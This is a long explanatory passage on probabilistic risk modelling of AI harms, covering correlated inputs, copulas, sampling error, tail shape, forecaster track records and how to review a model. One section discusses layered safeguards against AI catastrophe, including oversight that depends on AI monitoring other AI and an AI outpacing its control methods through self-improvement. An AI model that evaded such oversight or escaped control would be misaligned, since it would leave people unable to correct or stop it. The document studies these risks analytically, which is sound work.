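The commenter who first raised the problem invented two forecasters to show how far apart the answers can be. Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his total is about 94%. If we trust them equally and assume one of them is right about everything, the risk is the mean of their totals, 47%. Combining their totals by the geometric mean of odds instead gives 0.4%.

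The commenter used the 0.4% as the result of a model that splits the question into steps and treats them separately, but such a model gives a different number. If each step's answer comes at random from Aida or Bjorn, its mean probability is 54.5%, and 0.545<sup>6</sup> is 2.6%. Only one draw in 64 uses Bjorn's answer for all six steps, but those draws account for more than half of the 2.6%.

The commenter doubted that separate draws made sense. If Aida and Bjorn's differences on each step were unrelated, the same person would be the more optimistic one on all six only one time in 32. They more likely have different pictures of how AI works, which affect every answer. And if Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should also trust him less on the others. But the commenter didn't fully accept the 47% either, since someone can be right about one step and wrong about the next.

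Bates thought 0.4% was the better summary, because using 47% effectively rounds Aida's one in a million up to 1%. It does ignore the difference, but that is right for a single bet, because if there is an even chance that Bjorn is right, the risk is about 47% whether Aida's figure is one in a million or one in a thousand. Bates's usual advice to look at the whole distribution is more useful here, because the distribution consists of two widely separated possibilities.

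### Running the model at both extremes

The quickest way to see whether dependence matters is to run the model twice, once with independent inputs and once with all of them moving in perfect step. In Squiggle, the second version of the loss example uses one random draw for all three inputs:

```
z = normal(0, 1)
incidents = exp(2.30 + 1.40 * z)
orgsPerIncident = exp(2.30 + 1.40 * z)
lossPerOrg = exp(11.51 + 1.40 * z)
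yearlyLoss = incidents * orgsPerIncident * lossPerOrg
```

The numbers are the μ and σ of each input, so each input keeps its original range. With survey answers, the author can sort the answers to each question from lowest to highest, multiply all the lowest answers together, then all the second lowest, and so on. If the answers are all positive, the mean of these products is the highest that any way of matching the answers can give.

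The test takes little work because it doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. If both runs lead to the same decision, the author can publish both results without analyzing the correlation further, unless some inputs might move in opposite directions, which could push the mean below the independent result. The loss example clearly fails the test, with a mean of $189 million in one run and $68 billion in the other. When a model fails, its author has to say something about how the inputs are related.

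### A shared cause

Often the simplest fix is to model whatever makes the inputs correlated. *Independence Assumptions*, a set of notes from a forecasting course, uses the example of whether its lecturer, Jacob, will eat cereal at least once in the next week. Suppose the chance on any one day is 20%. If the days are independent, the chance for the week is 79%. But suppose there is a 25% chance that Jacob likes cereal and eats it on 80% of days, and otherwise he never eats it. The chance on any one day is still 20%, but the chance for the week is only 25%. In the notes' terms, whether Jacob likes cereal is a latent variable, a hidden fact that affects the chance on every day. The notes also cover the opposite kind of dependence, where eating cereal today makes it less likely tomorrow because the person may have run out or want a change.

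In the loss example, the shared cause could be how useful AI is to attackers:

```
aiHelp = 0.196 to 5.1
incidents = aiHelp * (1.96 to 51)
orgsPerIncident = aiHelp * (1.96 to 51)
lossPerOrg = aiHelp * (19600 to 510000)
yearlyLoss = incidents * orgsPerIncident * lossPerOrg
```

All three inputs use the same draw of `aiHelp`, which has a median of 1. Half of each input's σ² comes from `aiHelp` and half from its own range, so the logarithms of any two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The separate ranges have to be narrower than before, because if the author left incidents at `1 to 100` and multiplied by `aiHelp`, the 90% range would widen to about 0.6 to 168 and no longer match the author's original belief.

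Guesstimate has no setting for correlations, but two cells that refer to the same third cell share its draws, so this method works there too. In Squigglepy, running the earlier `b / a` example first will show whether the link holds.

Rival hypotheses need the same care. In the earlier mixture, criminals had a 20% chance of getting a tool that makes incidents 100 times more common. Suppose the tool would also make each incident hit ten times as many organisations. If the author writes a separate mixture for each input, the tool exists for one input and not for the other in 32% of draws. The author can avoid this by mixing finished results:

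```
withoutTool = (1 to 100) * (1 to 100) * (10000 to 1000000)
withTool = (100 to 10000) * (10 to 1000) * (10000 to 1000000)
yearlyLoss = mixture(withoutTool, withTool, [0.8, 0.2])
```

The mean is $38 billion, compared with $11 billion for two separate mixtures.

An author who includes a shared cause in a model has to name it and judge how strongly each input depends on it. Other people can then question that judgement more directly than they could a correlation given without a cause.

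### Inputs that depend on earlier ones

Sometimes one input affects another directly. The author can then let the second depend on the value drawn for the first:

```
incidents = 1 to 100
orgsPerIncident = 10 * (incidents / 10) ^ 0.5 * (0.136 to 7.35)
```

An expert can estimate the power, here 0.5, by considering how many organisations each incident would hit if there were 100 incidents instead of 10. With a power of 0.5, the median rises from 10 organisations per incident to about 32. The last range covers everything else that affects this number, and its width keeps the overall 90% range at 1 to 100.

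For events that either happen or don't, *Squigglepy* includes an example about a burglar alarm. An earthquake sets off the alarm 29% of the time if there is no burglary. Two neighbours, John and Mary, who don't know each other, may phone the owner when they hear it. During an earthquake, John phones about 30% of the time and Mary about 21%. Treating the calls as independent gives a 6% chance that both phone, but the real chance is about 18%, because both are reacting to the same alarm. The same approach handles the two-step chain from the start of this section:

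```
import squigglepy as sq

def both_steps():
    first = sq.event(0.5)
    second = sq.event(0.82 if first else 0.18)
    return first and second
```

About 41% of calls to this function return `True`.

The number of probabilities the user must supply doubles with each yes-or-no cause. The alarm has two possible causes, so it needs four probabilities, one for each combination. Ten causes would need 1,024. A chain model avoids most of this growth because each step matters only if all the earlier ones have happened.

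### Whole respondents

When the inputs come from a survey, the model can pick a person at random and use all of that person's answers. SaferAI did something similar when it drew every input from a single expert's distributions. A small change to the code gives a choice between mixing all the answers and keeping them together:

```
keep = 0.5
forecasts = []
for i in range(5000):
    lead = random.choice(people)
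    risk = 1
    for step in steps:
        person = lead if random.random() < keep else random.choice(people)
        risk *= person[step]
    forecasts.append(risk)
```

Setting `keep` to 0 gives Bates's method, and setting it to 1 takes all the estimates in a sample from one respondent. For Aida and Bjorn, the mean is 2.6% at 0, about 10% at 0.5 and 47% at 1. Intermediate values suit the commenter's view that someone who is right about one step is more likely, but not certain, to be right about the next.

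Keeping each person's answers together requires a record of who gave which answer, and people who skipped a question need special treatment. Published averages aren't enough, so a survey's organisers should release the individual answers with names removed. The method also keeps any errors shared across a person's answers.

### Rank correlation and copulas

If the author believes that inputs are related but can't say why, the remaining option is to state a correlation and have the software impose it. The usual measure is rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in a sorted list. The first three draws for the footpath had lengths of 3.1, 6.4 and 4.0 kilometres, which rank 1, 3 and 2. The hours per kilometre were 5.2, 2.9 and 7.5, which rank 2, 1 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is −0.5. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* describes rank correlation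 as a measure of monotonicity, meaning how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises.

Software can change the rank correlation by reordering the lists. Pairing the shortest path with the easiest ground, the middle one with the middle one, and the longest with the hardest would give a correlation of 1. The values stay the same, so each input keeps its range and shape, an advantage that Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* also points out. Squigglepy has a function that reorders the lists:

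```
import squigglepy as sq

a, b, c = sq.to(1, 100), sq.to(1, 100), sq.to(10_000, 1_000_000)
a, b, c = sq.correlate((a, b, c), 0.5)
n = 100_000
yearly_loss = (a @ n) * (b @ n) * (c @ n)
```

For these lognormals, a rank correlation of 0.5 is almost the same as a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms. The function also accepts a table with a different correlation for each pair of inputs. It raises an error if it can't get close to the requested values, which can happen when an input has only a few possible values.

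A copula is a more general way to link inputs. It is a joint distribution of percentiles, which specifies, for example, how often one input is above its 95th percentile when another is too. Dorsch (2025), in *Correlated Sampling Made Easy*, explains the idea behind it, which is that software can convert any continuous distribution into percentiles and back again. The most common version, the Gaussian copula, works as follows:

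1. Draw a set of values from bell curves that have the chosen correlations.
2. Convert each value into its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Find the value at that percentile in each input's own distribution.

In Python, for the first two inputs of the loss example:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import norm, lognorm

rng = np.random.default_rng()
z = rng.multivariate_normal([0, 0], [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], size=100_000)
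u = norm.cdf(z)
incidents = lognorm.ppf(u[:, 0], s=1.40, scale=10)
orgs_per_incident = lognorm.ppf(u[:, 1], s=1.40, scale=10)
```

In measurement problems, analysts usually have a distribution for each input and some estimates of the correlations, but no joint distribution. A seminar at NIST, the US standards institute, presented copulas as a way to build one. But many copulas fit the same correlations, and they can give different probabilities for joint extremes. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, when one input is above its 95th percentile, the other has a 24% chance of being above its own. At the 99.9th percentile, the chance is only 5%. Models of catastrophes depend heavily on joint extremes, and there is rarely any data on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, pricing models assumed that large numbers of mortgages were unlikely to default together, and many securities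 with top credit ratings later sold for less than half their face value.

These methods require the most from the user. Few people have an intuition for what a correlation of 0.3 means, and the user has to supply a correlation for every pair of inputs. Six inputs have 15 pairs, and the nine uncertain steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario have 36. The correlations also have to be consistent with one another, so three inputs can't all have strong negative correlations with each other. If the author can name the cause that the inputs share, it is usually easier to model that cause instead.

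### Safety layers that fail together

Dependence matters especially when a model includes several safeguards, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

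Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no information about the layers should still give a higher figure. Many of the best oversight methods would probably use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. Grossi supposes that half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, so oversight fails 75% of the time and the total risk is 9.4%. A successful research ban is also a crude form of oversight. If one-third of oversight's chance of success depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the total risk is 10.4%.

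Grossi calls the change from 6.25% to 9.4% an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. The figures are also not quite consistent with Grossi's assumption that aligned AI would always make oversight work. Under that assumption, this route would have the same 50% chance as alignment itself, but the calculation gives it 25%. The figures also rely on the principle that equal ignorance means equal probability, which Grossi admits is controversial. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the argument about the last layer holds. *AI Survival Stories* already asks for the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and a person who answers 50% every time has probably not considered what those failures would imply.

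Grossi links oversight to only two of the other layers. The effect is much larger if all four layers depend on a shared cause, such as how competent governments and AI companies turn out to be. Suppose each layer's chance of failing is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The chance that all four fail is 6.25% if those values are independent, but 33% if they are high or low together. Adding four more layers of the same kind reduces the chance that every layer fails to 0.4% in the independent case, but only to 22% in the shared-cause case, because the same circumstances can defeat all eight.

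Layers of protection are more likely to be independent when different people run them for different reasons. Grossi's example is Covid, where governments closed borders, households kept sick members apart and individuals washed their hands. Closing a border has little effect on whether people wash their hands. AI safeguards could be less independent, since the same few companies might be responsible for several of them.

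Trying to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an alarming incident leads to a campaign against AI research, and funding disappears. A powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where accidents held back research that might have produced safer reactors. A model that records only whether each layer worked can't represent this, because it doesn't distinguish a failed ban from one that nobody attempted. The modeler would have to add an input for whether people try to impose a ban, and make the chance that oversight works depend on it.

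## False precision and how to check a model

With independent inputs, the loss example has a mean of $189 million a year. The three digits suggest that someone knows the answer to the nearest million dollars, although each of the three inputs could be ten times higher or lower than its median. A result has false precision when it looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. The software may have made too few draws or picked an upper tail that the author never thought about. The author may have entered ranges that are too narrow or left something out of the formula. More draws reduce only sampling error, and the output looks equally exact whichever of these problems it has.

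### Too few draws

Each Monte Carlo run uses different random draws, so its results vary. The typical error of a mean is the standard deviation of the result divided by the square root of the number of draws, n. For a lognormal, the standard deviation is the mean multiplied by √(e<sup>σ²</sup> − 1), so

relative error of the mean = √(e<sup>σ²</sup> − 1) / √n

In the independent version of the loss example, σ² is 5.88 and e<sup>σ²</sup> is about 357. With Guesstimate's 5,000 draws, the typical error is 18.9 / 70.7, or 27% of the mean. A correlation of 0.5 between the inputs doubles σ², which squares e<sup>σ²</sup>, raising it to about 127,500. The typical error is then 357 / 70.7, or about five times the mean.

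| | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | $189 million | $3.6 billion |
| Typical error of the mean, 1,000 draws | 60% | 11 times the mean |
| Typical error of the mean, 5,000 draws | 27% | 5 times the mean |
| Typical error of the median, 5,000 draws | 4% | 6% |
| Typical error of the 95th percentile, 5,000 draws | 7% | 10% |
| Draws needed for a 5% error in the mean | 140,000 | 51 million |

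Running the model again and getting a similar mean doesn't show that the mean is right. Losses can't be negative, so a run's mean can't fall below zero, but a very large loss can push it far above the true mean. Most runs are therefore somewhat too low, and a few are far too high. In the correlated version, half of the mean comes from losses above $1.3 trillion, and there is a 55% chance that neither of two runs of 1,000 draws will include one. Runs without such a loss average $1.8 billion, so two of them can roughly agree and both be too low.

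Estimating the error from the draws has the same weakness. In the independent version, half of the variance comes from losses that occur once in 1.6 million draws. A run of 5,000 will almost never include one, so the error estimated from it is usually too small. Some programs also reuse the same random draws every time, so a rerun gives an identical answer however large the error is.

A better check is to calculate how much of the mean comes from the single largest draw:

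```
draws = np.sort(yearly_loss)
print(draws[-1] / draws.sum())
```

In a typical 5,000-draw run of the independent version, this share is around 7%, which is a lot for one draw. If the model only multiplies lognormals, the author can use the exact formula for the mean. Otherwise, the author can make more draws or rely on the median and percentiles, which are much more stable.

### A tail that nobody chose

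Even an exact mean depends on the shape of the upper tail. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a higher value but doesn't show how much higher. Squiggle uses a lognormal, but other distributions fit the same range and median. One is the log-uniform, in which the value's logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere between two fixed limits. Another is the log-logistic, in which the logarithm follows a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution's.

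| Shape of all three inputs | Number of incidents with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded | Mean yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 128 | $158 million |
| Lognormal | 760 | $189 million |
| Log-logistic | 2,200 | $590 million |

The mean triples between the last two rows, although every input has the same median and the same 90% range. The author can check how much the distribution's shape matters by changing it, keeping the ranges the same and comparing the means. If the means differ a lot, the author needs to think about the extreme values directly, such as whether a year like 2027 could bring 2,200 incidents. If it couldn't, an upper limit or a distribution with a thinner tail would better describe what the author believes.

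### How well forecasters' ranges have held up

Narrow ranges are harder to detect because they make the output look more informative. The best evidence about them comes from comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. These are the probabilities the forecasters had given to what AI actually achieved:

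| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because language models improved faster than expected and that affected every question.

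The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

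A group that expected fast progress made better forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks. The largest miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, where they forecast a score of 62% and the actual score was 82%. They also forecast that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

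They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a months-old starting value of $4.7 billion when the true value was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion, so an up-to-date value would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

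Newer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Overall ability probably rose less than the scores suggest, but the forecast was still much too low.

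In October 2026, Todd, a panel member, scored his own forecasts and everyone else's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

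Three of the five outcomes so far are inside Todd's intervals, and his other two forecasts were much too slow, though some of the questions run to the end of the year. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five 26% of the time. Five questions are too few to judge one person's ranges. The errors across many forecasters are stronger evidence, and for AI capabilities and revenue they are mostly in the same direction.

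This conclusion depends on what is measured. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and finds that AI has fallen short of forecasts on messier work inside AI companies. A modeller who widens a range because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores should be careful about applying the same correction to real attacks or research projects.

Disagreement between experts can suggest how much to widen one person's range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within each expert's forecasts made up about half of the total variation, and disagreement between experts the rest. If that is typical, one person's range captures only half of the variance, and including the rest multiplies σ by √2. An input of 1 to 100 becomes about 0.4 to 260. Widening all three inputs of the loss example this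 way doubles σ² for the result, as a correlation of 0.5 did, and raises the mean to the same $3.6 billion. The panel's split is an average across questions about AI, so it is only a rough guide for cyber losses.

Consulting more people helps less if they all think alike. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared two surveys about when AI could do essentially all human work. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the median dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Among 59 people at a 2026 meeting on existential risk, it ran from about 2032 to 2037. The surveys used different definitions and were taken at different times, but the commenter attributed most of the gap to who was asked. An author who surveyed only the second group would get a range that looked precise because the group's members already agreed.

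The record is even less useful for judging the probability of a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the resolved questions don't show whose estimates to believe. Participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

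### A formula that leaves something out

Some forecasts seem to miss because their ranges are too narrow, when the cause is how the forecast is structured. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

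She started from about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Two weeks later, METR published an estimate of 89 days per doubling since 2024. At that rate, five hours would become about 86 in a year. If both trends were plausible, the result was likely to be near either 20 hours or 86, but a single range centred on 24 gave little probability to the higher figure. Todd reports making the same mistake in his early forecasts, which were often halfway between the slower and faster trends.

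A mixture of the two trends would have avoided this. A modeller who can't think of an alternative has to look for one, preferably with help from someone who disagrees.

Cotra's forecast may also be impossible to score precisely. She changed her mind after METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's interval for a model it had tested was wider than Cotra's 20th-to-80th percentile range for one that didn't exist yet. A forecaster who treats such a measurement as a point estimate adds false precision to the forecasting model's inputs.

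### Whether explicit models help

If so many of the inputs are guesses, the formulas may not add much. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight first considered technical questions about *AI 2027*, such as which accelerating curve to use, then asked how much the mathematics contributed at all. dynomight describes the classic way to forecast as thinking hard and then using that thinking to "make up some numbers", but a mathematical model also needs made-up numbers.

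The formulas can even do harm by making the numbers harder to question. Anyone can dispute "probably around 2030", but disputing the same opinion takes time and some programming skill when it is spread across a dozen parameters and thousands of simulations. titotal, who found errors in the *AI 2027* simulations, suspected that the scenario had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

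Defenders of explicit models reply that a hidden guess is no better than a visible one and is much harder to correct. One commenter, who had spent over a decade in technology forecasting, put *AI 2027* in the top 1% of such reports and said that the value of these reports doesn't usually come from believing their conclusions. Another defender complained that when writers make up some numbers and add a dozen caveats, readers often ignore the caveats and accuse the writers of claiming to be rigorous.

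A third commenter thought the authors shared the blame, because readers would have found the uncertainty harder to ignore if the title had been "AI 2027–2047". That range is wider than the single year most readers remembered, but it would still have understated the uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165.

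As Todd notes, that year in *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely timing, not their median. The most likely date comes before the median when the upper tail is long. For example, if the wait for an event has a lognormal 90% range of 1 to 25 years, the median is 5 years, but the curve peaks at 1.9 years, and there is an 84% chance that the wait will be longer than that. A story set at the peak can fairly illustrate what might happen, but a reader who takes it as the expected date will usually expect the event too soon.

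By November 2026 the forecast had moved towards the year in the title. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". If superintelligence did arrive that year, it would fall around the 10th percentile of his January distribution, which is unlikely but shouldn't shock a well-calibrated forecaster. It would also be weak evidence of the model's quality, because a range of 168 years is compatible with almost any outcome.

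The exchange partly supports both sides. titotal could find the mistakes, and the authors could fix them, only because the assumptions and code were public. Nobody could have checked a bare prediction that AI would take over research in 2027 in the same way. But finding the mistakes took titotal, a computational physicist, a long time, and by then the project's website had received almost a million visitors. Publishing a model helps the few people who examine it, while everyone else mainly sees the headline and gets an impression of rigour.

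Explicit predictions are also easier to grade, but the grades can have false precision too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. By July, new data had raised the main estimate to about 75%. At the original 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion at that time, according to Todd.

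### Reviewing a model

A reviewer can catch many of these problems by checking a model in a fixed order, starting with the easiest checks. The loss example is small enough to check quickly.

The first things to check are units and limits, including whether the most extreme draws are possible. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted scores on METR's RE-Bench above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest average score anyone could get. The loss example has correct units, but the largest of 5,000 draws is typically about $67 billion. That could mean 190 incidents in one country, each hitting 190 organisations that lose an average of $1.9 million. An author who finds this absurd should limit the inputs.

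The next step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs or assumptions to see which of them the result depends on. In a product of independent lognormals, each input's share of the uncertainty is its own σ² divided by the total σ². The three inputs in the loss example have equal shares. If the author could narrow the loss per organisation to between $50,000 and $200,000, its share would fall to 4%, and further research on it would do little to narrow the result. For more complicated formulas, the reviewer can fix one input at a time at its median and see how much the output range shrinks. Fixing the number of incidents at 10 in the loss example leaves a range of $385,000 to $260 million, so the total loss would still be very uncertain even if the number of incidents were known exactly.

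Changing inputs one at a time can miss combinations that matter only together, and it doesn't test the assumptions behind the ranges. Those need separate runs:

| Change to the loss example | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $189 million |
| Each range narrowed from a factor of 100 to a factor of 25 | $10 million | $42 million |
| Log-logistic inputs | $10 million | $590 million |
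| Correlation of 0.5 between the inputs | $10 million | $3.6 billion |
| 20% chance of a tool that makes incidents 100 times more common | $20 million | $3.9 billion |

The median hardly moves, while the mean varies by a factor of more than 90. The model is therefore usable as it is for estimating a typical year, but not for pricing insurance, which depends on the mean.

To test the formula itself, the author could build a second model that multiplies the country's total losses from break-ins by the share in which investigators find that the attacker used AI, instead of counting incidents. With invented ranges of $2 billion to $10 billion for the total and 0.5% to 10% for the share, the median is $100 million, the 90% range is $18 million to $550 million, and the mean is $171 million. The mean and the upper end are close to the original model's, but the median is ten times higher, a difference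 the author would miss by comparing only the means. Perhaps the original range of `1 to 100` covers only conspicuous attacks and leaves out thousands of ordinary break-ins in which the attacker used a chatbot.

The reviewer should then compare the code with the text, because a program can run without errors and still calculate something other than what its author describes, as the *AI 2027* simulations did. In the loss example, the text counts only break-ins in which investigators find AI use. The label in the code is just `incidents`, so a later user might enter an estimate of all AI-assisted attacks, including those that nobody identifies. A comment in the code would prevent that. Survey questions need the same check. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error related to a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements, and the institute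 revised its report.

Rebuilding a model independently catches mistakes that the author and the first reviewer both overlook. Someone else writes the model from its description, without seeing the code, and compares the results. A second version from Squiggle AI doesn't count as fully independent. For the loss example, a rebuild with 5,000 draws should give a median within about 9% of the exact $10 million in 19 runs out of 20. A larger gap probably means a mistake. The two means can differ much more by chance, so comparing them is a poor test.

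Outsiders can't rebuild a model when the important data are secret. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on their November 2026 report, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusion. Outsiders can still check how forecasters used it.

Comparing a model with past outcomes requires forecasts written down beforehand, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to register theirs. A modeller could also run the loss example for a past year, using only what people knew at the time. The 90% range for the total is so wide that a correct total would prove little, so it is better to compare each input with its actual value. A forecaster with accurate 90% ranges will miss three or more of ten unrelated outcomes only 7% of the time. If the ranges capture only 70% of outcomes,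 three or more misses will happen 62% of the time. The model should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that losses will keep growing at last year's rate.

Rounding comes last because the earlier checks show how many digits are justified. With a sampling error of 27%, $189 million is too precise, and the sensitivity table shows that the mean depends too heavily on its assumptions to be reported without them. The author could instead report that a typical year would cost between $10 million and $100 million, depending on the formula, that a very bad year could cost over $500 million, and that the mean could be anywhere from tens of millions to several billion dollars.
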